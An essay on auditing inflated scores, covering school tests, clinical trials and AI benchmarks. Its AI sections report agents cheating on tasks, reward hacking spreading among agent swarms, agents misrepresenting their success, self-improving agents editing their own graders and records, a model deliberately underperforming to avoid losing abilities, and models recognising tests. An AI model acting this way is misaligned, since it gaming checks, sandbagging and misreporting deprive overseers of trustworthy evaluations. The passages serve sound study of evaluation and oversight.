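Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated while working as agents. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table includes four rates from Gray Swan's page and four from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

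| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than reward tampering. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also counts it as cheating when an agent reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

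The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Training capable models therefore does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating, and a school could reduce its risk considerably by choosing a different model. But even at 0.8%, an agent would cheat on about eight of every thousand similar tasks. A low rate is also itself a test result, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues its grader's approval may do well on tests of its behaviour for that reason.

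A model's rate of cheating can also change with its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. On new problems with no teammates' work shown, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none.

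Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it. Serious cases appear to be less common in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

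### Altered checks that later versions inherit

When a coding agent corrupts a test result, the damage can last longer if the agent is also improving itself. Such an agent edits its harness, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and tests. It then tries the new version on some tasks and keeps the version with the best record. If the harness also contains the code that scores or records the results, an edit to that code can pass to every later version.

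Suppose the tutor revises its own software each term, including its marking program. Version A teaches 60 of 100 pupils to add fractions and marks accurately, so it reports 60. Version B teaches only 55, but its marking program passes half of the pupils who should fail, so it reports 77.5 on average. The tutor keeps version B because of its higher score and builds on it. A later version that marked accurately would have to teach at least 78 pupils to replace it. One that taught 70 would be rejected, although it would be the best teacher so far. This can happen even if the tutor's model never changes, because keeping the version with the highest recorded score favors generous marking in much the same way as reinforcement learning does.

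Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such edits in the published records of five self-improving systems. Their auditor, a language model, flagged at least one edit in 18% of one system's revision rounds and in 85% of another's. The other three systems fell between 30% and 74%. The flagged edits often survived in the line of versions that led to the best agent.

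These figures overstate how often agents faked an improvement. Wang and colleagues count any edit that breaks one of seven obligations, including keeping complete records and attributing results to the right source, whether or not the edit raised a score. The auditor also makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues tested it on planted edits, it missed about 25% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. The rate is probably lower for ordinary edits, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering. The evidence that altered checks can persist is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

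### Why a locked grader may not be enough

The obvious precaution is to put the grader where the agent can't change it. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will always be enough, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Even a secure grader has to accept work from the agent, and its verdict is only as reliable as its test of that work.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 456 agent runs that people had reviewed for cheating, drawn from more than 31,000 public runs on three tests of AI agents, and compared six common ways of isolating parts of a test. Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the opportunities for agents to interfere with it or see protected information. None of the six methods helped when a grader gave credit after its own check had failed, or when the test did not measure what the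 task was meant to achieve.

Agents also don't always cheat when they can, so the same faulty test can have both honest and dishonest runs. Zheng and colleagues used evidence from the testing system itself to tell them apart. Their method classified 96% of runs correctly, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript of the agent's work. A developer therefore needs both a grader and records that the agent can't edit.

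For the tutor, locking the gradebook and running the marking program on a separate computer would prevent the 20-point changes, but not the inflation from a quiz that covers only half the course.

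## Checking a score with a second, independent test

If the school gives the tutor's half-course quiz every term, even a grader on a separate computer will keep reporting the same inflated score. According to the third premise, nobody can tell from the score alone that it is inflated. A second test can reveal the inflation, as the national assessment did for the state tests. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, explains why. If a score supports a conclusion about a whole subject, pupils who improve on one sample of questions should also improve on another. Pupils who improve only on the questions they practised for have learnt the test rather than the subject.

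Checking a test before schools adopt it can't replace checking its scores against a second test afterwards. Ho and Polikoff describe a common division of labour in which the developer first gathers evidence that pupils' scores are valid, and whoever later uses the scores to judge schools has to justify that use separately. Evidence from a trial in which nothing depends on the scores can't justify that use, because nobody had a reason to push the scores up.

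### Four conditions for a sound audit

An audit test should measure the same thing as the original test. Kentucky came close to this ideal because its legislature required the state test to follow the frameworks of the national assessment. When fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on the national one, it was hard to attribute the gap to differences in what the tests covered.

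People still disagree about how closely two tests should match. After No Child Left Behind became law, the board that oversees the national assessment convened a panel on using it to check state tests. The panel concluded that any growth on the national assessment should be enough to confirm growth on a state's test, because the two might differ in format or difficulty. By that rule, New York's small gain on the national assessment would have confirmed a gain about seven times as large on its own test. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel mistook the design of the state test for what the test is meant to measure. If pupils can add fractions only when the question comes in the usual format, the difference in format doesn't excuse the gap between the tests, because it is the reason the state's score is too high.

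The audit test should be one that nobody has prepared for. If teachers know its questions or style, they can inflate the scores on both tests, and the two will then agree because both are inflated. A new paper from the same template has this fault even if no one has seen it. Koretz found that New York tested one seventh-grade skill, comparing numbers in scientific notation, with five questions in four years. Four of them showed numbers such as 3.2 × 10⁵ and asked which was largest. A teacher can tell pupils to pick the number with the largest small raised figure and, if two are tied, the one with the larger figure in front. Pupils who have memorised this will also get a new question of the same kind right on a second paper, even if they don't know what an exponent is.

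Pupils also need to try equally hard on both tests, and Phelps doubts they do when nothing is at stake. Longer written questions, which audits often use to avoid multiple-choice tricks, can make this worse. Koretz and Béguin know of a high-school trial with nothing at stake in which most pupils left the difficult written questions blank.

The people whose work is being judged must also be unable to see the second test's questions early, change the answers or decide who takes it. Kentucky's later gains on the national assessment are hard to interpret partly because the share of pupils excluded from it had more than doubled.

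Few audits satisfy all four conditions. Chicago's retests fell short on effort, but they included comparison groups that showed how much this mattered.

### The Chicago retests

Each spring, about 100,000 pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. The district used the results to decide which schools to put on probation, which pupils had to attend summer school and perhaps repeat a year, and which could apply to the most sought-after selective schools. Many school staff had access to the test booklets, and supervision was fairly lax.

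The district retested about 100 classes a year as a quality check. Specially trained staff from its accountability office gave a different version of the test three to four weeks later and closely guarded the answer sheets. The district used to choose the classes at random, but had more recently chosen those with the largest gains. In 2002, Arne Duncan, who ran the district, invited two outside researchers to help choose the classes. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes what happened.

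They looked at pupils' answers as well as their scores. From each pupil's past results and background, they estimated how likely the pupil was to give each possible answer to each question. They then looked for classes whose answers were very unlikely to have arisen by chance. In some, many pupils had given the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, as they would if a teacher had filled in a block of answer sheets. In others, pupils had missed the easy questions but got the hard ones right. The method came from research later published as *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003), which estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. That research had also checked whether a class's gains disappeared the following year. In spring 2002 the next year's scores did not exist yet, so the retest had to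 show whether the gains were real.

The district retested 117 classes, of which 76 were under suspicion. The table gives average results in points on the test's scale. A pupil typically gains about 15 points a year. Each randomly chosen class retook only one part of the test, so the table combines reading and mathematics results for those classes.

| Type of class | Classes | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain over the year | Maths: change on retest |
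|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous accusation | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | – | – |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

In reading, the most suspect classes lost more than a year's growth when they were retested a few weeks later. Randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points on the retest, which limits how much of the suspect classes' fall could have come from innocent causes such as low effort, a harder paper or forgetting. Low effort was plausible because the supervisors told pupils in both groups that the retest would not affect them.

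The other explanation is luck, since a class with a very large gain probably had some good fortune, such as questions that happened to suit it, and can expect to do less well the next time. The random classes had ordinary gains, so they can't rule this out, but the 17 classes with large gains and no suspicious answers can, since they should have had much the same luck. In reading, those 17 classes lost nothing, but the comparison isn't perfect because their original gains were smaller than those of the suspect classes. The comparison is fairer in mathematics, where the two groups had almost equal original gains of 28.8 and 30.0 points. The suspect classes then lost 7.4 points more than the others, or about half a year's growth, which is a smaller difference than in reading.

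The averages do not depend on a few extreme classes. The largest fall in reading among the 17 unsuspicious classes was seven points, and more than 80% of the most suspect classes fell further.

The retest also cleared some teachers. The 17 classes kept a reading gain of 21.1 points, compared with a city average of 14.3. The district had recently been retesting the classes with the largest gains, so a teacher attracted attention simply by doing well. By combining the answer patterns with the retest, the district could identify teachers whose results deserved a reward or a closer look from colleagues. An outside test would also benefit an honest AI tutor with an implausibly good result.

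The 21 classes with suspicious answers but no unusual gains are the best evidence for the third premise. Their reading gain of 16.6 points looked slightly better than average, so a check for sudden jumps would have missed them. On the retest, the gain was 7.8 points, or about half a year's growth. Jacob and Levitt suspect that these teachers had taught their pupils little and cheated to hide it.

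But the retest was another version of the same test. It could expose altered answers, but a trick that worked on the first version would probably have worked on the second. Jacob and Levitt claim only that the 17 teachers almost certainly did not cheat in any way that a retest would reveal. The teachers may still have coached their pupils or skipped untested topics. To detect that, the district would have needed a test with different content and an unfamiliar style.

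A suspicious pattern of answers was not proof of cheating either. In mathematics, the most suspect classes still showed a gain of 19.3 points on the retest, more than the city average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt think they had probably picked out some good teachers as well, because large gains were one of their grounds for suspicion. The district investigated the 29 classes whose scores fell the most, by an average of more than a year's growth, but had not finished when Jacob and Levitt wrote. They knew of only one case in the previous ten years in which the district had punished anyone for this kind of cheating.

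### Audit questions inside the ordinary test

Chicago had money to retest at most 120 of its nearly 7,000 classes, although Jacob and Levitt's earlier work implied that about 200 cheated each year. Elsewhere there may be no suitable second test, since the national assessment covers only three grades, and not every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed putting the audit inside the original test, which they call a self-monitoring assessment. Outsiders write and mark all the questions, so this is not self-grading, despite the name. The audit questions are part of a test that counts, so pupils have no reason to try less hard on them, and the same pupils take both parts.

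Audit questions either cover important material that the test habitually leaves out (content audit items) or present the usual material in an unfamiliar way (style audit items). For the Pythagorean theorem, a style audit item might give pupils a calculator and a triangle whose third side is not a whole number, so memorised ratios such as 3:4:5 would not help.

Suppose the tutor's pupils get 80% of the routine questions right and 65% of the audit questions. The 15-point gap is not all inflation, because the audit questions may simply be harder. For any group of pupils, and leaving chance aside,

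routine score − audit score = inflation + difference in difficulty

If pupils score 15 points lower on the audit questions than on the main test, and uncoached pupils would also have scored 10 points lower on them, the inflation is 5 points. That 10-point difference is hard to estimate. A test designer can include audit questions from the first year, before teachers have learnt what to expect, and use that year's gap as the baseline. But the designer doesn't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers who see the audit questions every year can prepare for those too. Rotating several sets of audit questions reduces this risk.

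Alternatively, the designer can wait a few years, study the past papers and preparation books, and aim the audit at the tricks people actually use. By then the routine scores may already be inflated, so nobody can measure the normal gap between routine and audit scores in the same schools. Koretz and Béguin suggest measuring it in another state or district where the test doesn't count. But schools there would have little reason to take part, and their pupils wouldn't have much incentive to do their best.

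There is a way to learn something without knowing the difference in difficulty. If it is the same for two groups of pupils, it disappears when one gap is subtracted from the other:

gap in group A − gap in group B = inflation in group A − inflation in group B

If the gap between the two tests is 15 points for the tutor's pupils and 11 for pupils at a school without the tutor, the first group's scores are inflated by 4 points more than the second's. This comparison doesn't measure the total inflation, so if both groups' scores are inflated by 20 points, it will show no difference.

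### Three trials in New York

New York was a good place to test audit questions because its scores were known to be inflated. After the comparison with the national assessment, the state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents had said publicly that the results were misleading and had promised less predictable tests. In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) ran three trials on the state's mathematics tests in fourth, seventh and eighth grade. They wanted to find out whether audit questions could detect the inflation, not to measure it again.

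In one trial, the researchers put six audit questions into versions of a practice test that New York State was using to try out new questions. The samples were small, and pupils may not have tried hard. In another, they put audit questions into the real test, which gave them far more pupils but only four audit questions for each. The third trial was unplanned. The state had lengthened its test and added questions on parts of the curriculum it had never tested, and the researchers used these as the audit. They took most of the questions for the two planned trials from other public tests, including those of Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which New York's teachers had no reason to prepare for.

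The main comparison was between pupils who had scored up to three marks below the pass mark the year before and all other pupils. Teachers had the strongest reason to coach those just below the mark. In fourth grade, seven versions of the test gave results reliable enough to analyse. In all seven, the gap between routine and audit questions was significantly larger for the pupils just below the pass mark (p < 0.001 in six of the seven). In the trial with the most statistical power, the gap was also larger for pupils from poor families, but this effect was only about a third as large.

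The other results were less encouraging. Most of the seventh-grade audit questions were barely harder than the routine ones, which suggests they did not work as audits. Koretz and colleagues had deliberately changed very little in their style audit items, so that only the unfamiliar feature could explain a difference in results, but they may have changed too little to catch a coached pupil. In one grade, the state seems to have made its routine questions less predictable, which left little contrast between them and the audit questions. Each pupil also answered so few audit questions that the gap for any one pupil was mostly noise, and the researchers left out the versions where it was noisiest.

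The fourth-grade results are good evidence that audit questions can show where inflation is worst, provided that these questions would not have been harder for pupils near the pass mark anyway. The researchers thought this assumption was reasonable because the changes were incidental and should matter only to pupils who had practised the usual form. The null results are harder to interpret, because a self-monitoring assessment may find no extra gap either when the scores are sound or when the audit questions are too few or too similar to the routine ones. A null result therefore can't clear an individual teacher in the way that Chicago's retest could.

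The proposal met criticism as soon as it appeared. Briggs (2010) argued for experiments instead, in *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. An advantage of experiments is that assigning classes to tests at random removes the need to assume that two groups would have found the audit questions equally hard. Koretz had used an experiment in the first study of score inflation, published in 1991, which found that third-grade mathematics scores in one district were too high by half a school year, four years after the district had changed its test. But an experiment needs a district willing to take part, and politicians usually have no incentive to allow a study that might discredit their results. Audit questions, by contrast, could run every year as part of the normal test.

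*Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010) also responds to the proposal and discusses computerised adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question according to the pupil's earlier answers. An adaptive test needs a large and varied stock of questions to stay secure. Such a stock would also make coaching less effective, which may be better than detecting it afterwards, but only if the questions varied in the right ways. A thousand Pythagorean questions with whole-number sides would be as predictable as ten. Testing agencies often want similar questions because they make it easier to compare results from year to year. Koretz accepts that this similarity reduces random error, but warns that it can produce a more precise estimate of the wrong thing.

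### Second tests for AI systems

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a scoring method. Anyone can study a public benchmark, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and companies have an interest in high scores. Researchers have audited these scores by writing new questions, keeping questions private, and having experts grade the work again.

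For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write roughly 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a widely used public set, in features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Those leading models served as a comparison group, like the Chicago classes that were not under suspicion, because their scores should have fallen too if the new problems had been harder. The two sets meet the condition of a common target unusually well, but their similarity also limits the audit, as it did the Chicago retest, because a model that had learnt only the style of GSM8K would do well on both.

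A related check is to test whether a model can answer questions without the information it should need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models bug reports from real software projects and asked which file contained the bug, without showing them the software. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark for coding agents, and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Models probably remembered the benchmark, which would explain some of the difference. The other projects may also have been less famous or had less revealing bug reports, so it is doubtful that the two sets of tasks were equally hard.

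Private tests deal with preparation more directly. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) includes coding tasks from public projects and others from the private software of start-up companies, which models are very unlikely to have seen in training. The two best models solved about 23% of the public tasks but only 15–18% of the private ones. Again, the two sets of tasks may not measure the same thing, because commercial software may be harder to repair than public software. Without a group of models known not to have trained on the public projects, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from harder tasks and how much from inflated public scores. It is also difficult to keep the private tasks secret. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, and from then on their secrecy depends on the developer's promises and record-keeping.

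One way to check a score is to have experts regrade the same work. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026), in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, asked maintainers of three software projects in the benchmark to review patches by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. This suggests that part of the raw rejection rate reflects strict or inconsistent reviewing, and the figure of one half is already adjusted for that.

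The agents could not alter the maintainers' verdicts and had not trained to please these reviewers, so the second test was independent in both respects. Whether it measured the same thing as the first is more debatable. The automatic tests check whether a patch fixes the bug without breaking anything else, while maintainers also care about whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. Someone who only wants the bug fixed could fairly say that the automatic score was not inflated. The agents also had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human programmer would. Regrading also can't detect memorised tasks, because a remembered patch may be excellent. A second grader works best where questions have a definite solution, as they did for Zhou's self-approving model, because then there is no dispute about what should be measured.

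### Models that recognise a test

A second test is a fair check on a language model's score only if the model makes a comparable effort on both tests. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with documents implying that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their mathematical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the questions right, compared with 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well. An auditor who didn't know about the documents would have concluded that its ordinary scores were grossly inflated.

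An audit can also be too reassuring if the system being audited recognises it as a test. Suppose the school hires an outsider to watch whether the tutor changes the gradebook, and the tutor behaves well whenever he suspects an inspection. The audit will then agree with the ordinary record, although the tutor still changes grades when nobody is watching. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On the AUROC scale, where guessing gives 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that can tell the difference won't necessarily act on it, but the auditor can't assume that it behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

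Chicago accounted for low effort by measuring it in classes whose scores weren't inflated, and auditors can use a similar control for models. An auditor can take tasks on which the model's ordinary performance is well established and present them in the same form as the audit. If the results change, the model is responding to the form of the audit, and the size of the change is an estimate of how much to allow for it.

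## Developers who measure the effects of their own products

Most of what a school reads about an AI tutor before buying it will come from the company that makes it, although the school can commission an independent audit. The company designs the intervention, runs the trial and reports the effect. Because it makes most of the decisions that shape the result, it can overstate the effect without changing any pupil's answers.

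Suppose the company wants to show that its tutor teaches fractions better than ordinary lessons do. It can choose a favourable measure, such as a test that uses the tutor's own diagrams. It can compare the tutor's pupils with pupils who got no extra help, although a fairer comparison would be with pupils who spent the same time with a textbook. Its staff can mark written answers unblinded, knowing which pupils used the tutor. It can also publish selectively, by running several trials and reporting only the good ones. If the tutor had no effect and each trial had a standard error of 5 points, the best of five trials would show a gain of nearly 6 points on average.

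A school that knows which of these channels inflated a result also knows what to ask for next time.

### Assessors who know which patients had the treatment

Medicine has the cleanest evidence on unblinded judgement, because some trials have had two people assess each patient, one who knew which treatment the patient had received and one who was blinded to it. A Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis did this with neurologists. *The impact of blinding on the results of a randomized, placebo-controlled multiple sclerosis clinical trial* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 1994) reported that the unblinded neurologists saw a benefit from plasma exchange, a way of filtering the blood, at several check-ups, while the blinded neurologists saw none.

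In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected 21 trials, covering 4,391 patients, that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. Most of the outcomes required some judgement, such as how well a patient could function. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

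Suppose the blinded assessor finds 60 of 100 untreated patients still ill, and 50 of 100 treated ones. The odds of still being ill are 1.5 without the treatment and 1 with it, so the odds ratio is 0.67. A 36% exaggeration lowers the ratio to 0.43, as if the unblinded assessor had found only 39 of the treated patients still ill. The apparent benefit grows from 10 patients in every 100 to 21, although the assessors disagree about only 11 of the 200 patients.

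A companion review in 2013 covered outcomes measured on a scale, such as symptom severity. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors raised the estimated effect by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68%, though the confidence interval ran from 14% to 230%.

Both assessors judged the same patients after the same treatment, so these reviews come close to isolating the effect of unblinded judgement. They also show that assessors can favour a treatment they don't own. But the size of the bias varied a great deal, and in some trials the unblinded assessors were harsher. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found no clear average difference between trials with and without blinding, in a sample of 1,153 trials. That sample is far larger, but the study compares trials of varying quality, so other differences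 between them could have hidden the bias. The trials with two assessors are better evidence that the bias exists, and the larger study is a reason not to subtract 36% from every unblinded result.

The company could easily blind its test of the tutor by mixing the answer sheets from both groups and removing the names before anyone marked them. Blinding would make no difference to a multiple-choice quiz, because marking one requires no judgment.

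### Tests by the people who designed the lessons

Education researchers often write the tests used to evaluate the programmes they study. *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) compared 645 studies of preschool, reading, mathematics and science programmes. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations on tests made by the researchers or developers and 0.20 on independent tests.

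These averages come from different studies, and studies with home-made tests may differ in other ways. Small trials, for instance, also reported effects about twice as large as those in big trials. Slavin and Madden (2011) came closer to isolating the choice of measure in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* by looking for studies that gave the same pupils both kinds of test. In seven mathematics studies, the average effect was 0.45 on tests of material that only the programme had taught and −0.03 on independent tests. In ten reading studies, the averages were 0.51 and 0.06.

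Researchers can have a good reason to write a new test. A broad state exam may contain only two questions on fractions, too few to detect the effect of even a good fractions course. A programme that teaches something new, such as how to design an experiment, may have no existing test. But a result on the researcher's own test supports only the conclusion that pupils learnt what the programme taught them, which is to be expected if the comparison group never had the lessons. A school may have the broader aim of improving mathematics overall, and on average the seven programmes did not achieve that.

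### Comparisons and missing trials

The effect of the choice of comparison is harder to isolate. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Of the 33 sponsored by a drug company, 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. The paper is titled *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, and these results can't all be true of the same patients at suitable doses. A sponsor can give the rival drug at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects. Heres and colleagues found possible bias in doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the reports, so the 90% can't be attributed to the choice of comparison alone.

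Selective publication is easier to measure when someone has a complete list of trials. The US Food and Drug Administration receives the results of the trials that companies run to get a drug approved, whether or not the companies publish them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 such trials with the medical journals. The agency had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. Each published trial may still have been properly blinded and used a standard measure.

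*Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison, Inns and colleagues, 2020) compared about 170 studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research against fixed standards. Studies that developers had carried out or commissioned reported effects about 70% larger than independent studies did. The gap remained among programmes with both kinds of evaluation, so it did not arise simply because developers studied better programmes.

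The Clearinghouse rejects tests that match a programme too closely, so the worst of the developers' own tests were probably excluded before the comparison began. The remaining difference could come from selective publication, more careful delivery when the developer was watching, or the choice of schools where the programme was likely to work. Wolf and colleagues could not separate these explanations. More careful delivery would not be a bias if buyers will get the same support.

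### OpenAI's trial of study mode

AI tutoring is now at the same stage. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which instructs the model to guide students through a problem and check their understanding before giving an answer. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The other two groups used different versions of study mode and swapped versions between the two subjects.

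In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher than the control group. This is a relative difference, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks, students with study mode would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, students with study mode also scored higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from no effect. OpenAI notes that technical problems reduced the time some of the neuroscience students spent studying.

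Parts of the study's design make it less likely to overstate the benefit. OpenAI assigned the groups at random and counted every student who had access to study mode, including those who barely used it. Including them usually lowers the estimated effect, but a college would want to know the effect across all students with access before buying. OpenAI also published the disappointing results in one subject alongside the good results in the other, whereas makers of antidepressants often left disappointing results unpublished.

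The study's main weakness is that no group used ChatGPT without study mode. OpenAI wanted to know whether study mode's way of teaching improves learning, but the microeconomics gain could have come from having any capable chatbot to ask. OpenAI adds that each version of study mode separately beat the control group, but both comparisons used the same control students, so they don't independently confirm each other. If those students happened to be weak, that would have made both versions look better than they were. OpenAI also does not say who wrote or marked the exams, so a reader can't rule out the other channels. Its early results support a narrower claim, that access to study mode helped these students in one subject out of two.

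### A new measure of learning

OpenAI instead concluded from the trial that exams are too narrow a measure. A test at the end of a course can't show whether students still remember the material months later, or whether improving their recall reduced their persistence or motivation. To follow the same learners over time, OpenAI has developed a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and the SCALE Initiative at Stanford.

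Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a page of advice on generative AI, warns that "if you have to invent a new measure to show that your product works", people will question the measure and the motive. The suspicion is reasonable because of what happened with researcher-made tests, and because OpenAI introduced the new measure after a mixed result on the old one. But the suite could also produce results that reflect badly on OpenAI. A company that only wanted flattering figures would have little reason to measure whether its product makes students give up sooner. OpenAI is also right that exams miss a great deal.

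Whether the suite can be trusted depends more on who controls each part of it.

| Part of the measurement | Who controls or supplies it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the instructions that shape its teaching | OpenAI |
| Records of students' conversations | OpenAI, which shares data with researchers |
| Automatic graders that score those conversations | OpenAI, in a framework it created with Tartu and Stanford |
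| Tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking | Other organisations designed them, but ChatGPT delivers them |
| Exam scores, classroom observations and attendance | Schools and other partners, where available |

The graders pick out moments of learning in a conversation, then score whether the student met a goal and whether the model taught well. OpenAI also intends to use the suite to improve its models. If it trains ChatGPT to score higher with these graders, the scores will become weaker evidence that students are learning, just as state test scores did once teachers taught to the test. The graders may also miss the same mistakes that ChatGPT misses if they are built on related models.

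Students who don't use ChatGPT produce no conversation records, so the graders can compare two versions of study mode but can't compare study mode with a textbook. A student might also learn to persist with a chatbot but become less willing to persist alone, and the graders would detect only the first change. To measure the effect of ChatGPT itself, researchers need the tests or the partners' exam scores from students with and without access.

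The partners are well placed to do this. The suite is being tried with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18, and a randomised trial is under way to validate it. Stanford Graduate School of Education's *How is ChatGPT impacting schools, really?* describes a related project in which OpenAI supplies data from real classrooms and Stanford's researchers study it. Susanna Loeb, who leads SCALE, points out that few of the AI tools now in schools have been meaningfully evaluated. Researchers could hardly study students' conversations without the company that holds them.

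Under this arrangement, outside researchers do much of the analysis, but OpenAI still decides what data to share. It says it will publish findings alongside its partners, but not whether they may publish an unfavourable result that it would prefer to withhold. When the suite was launched, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted that no long-term results had yet been published. The Estonian trial will be much more convincing if Tartu and Stanford specify the main outcome in advance and include an exam that OpenAI and its graders had no part in.

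### Anthropic's account of its own acceleration

AI companies also measure what their models do inside the company. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess, among other things, how much its models are speeding up its own research. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities before safeguards are ready, so a low estimate is reassuring. A company may also have reasons to prefer a high estimate, since investors like progress.

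METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model, automating research. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much about overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

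The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

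The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold.

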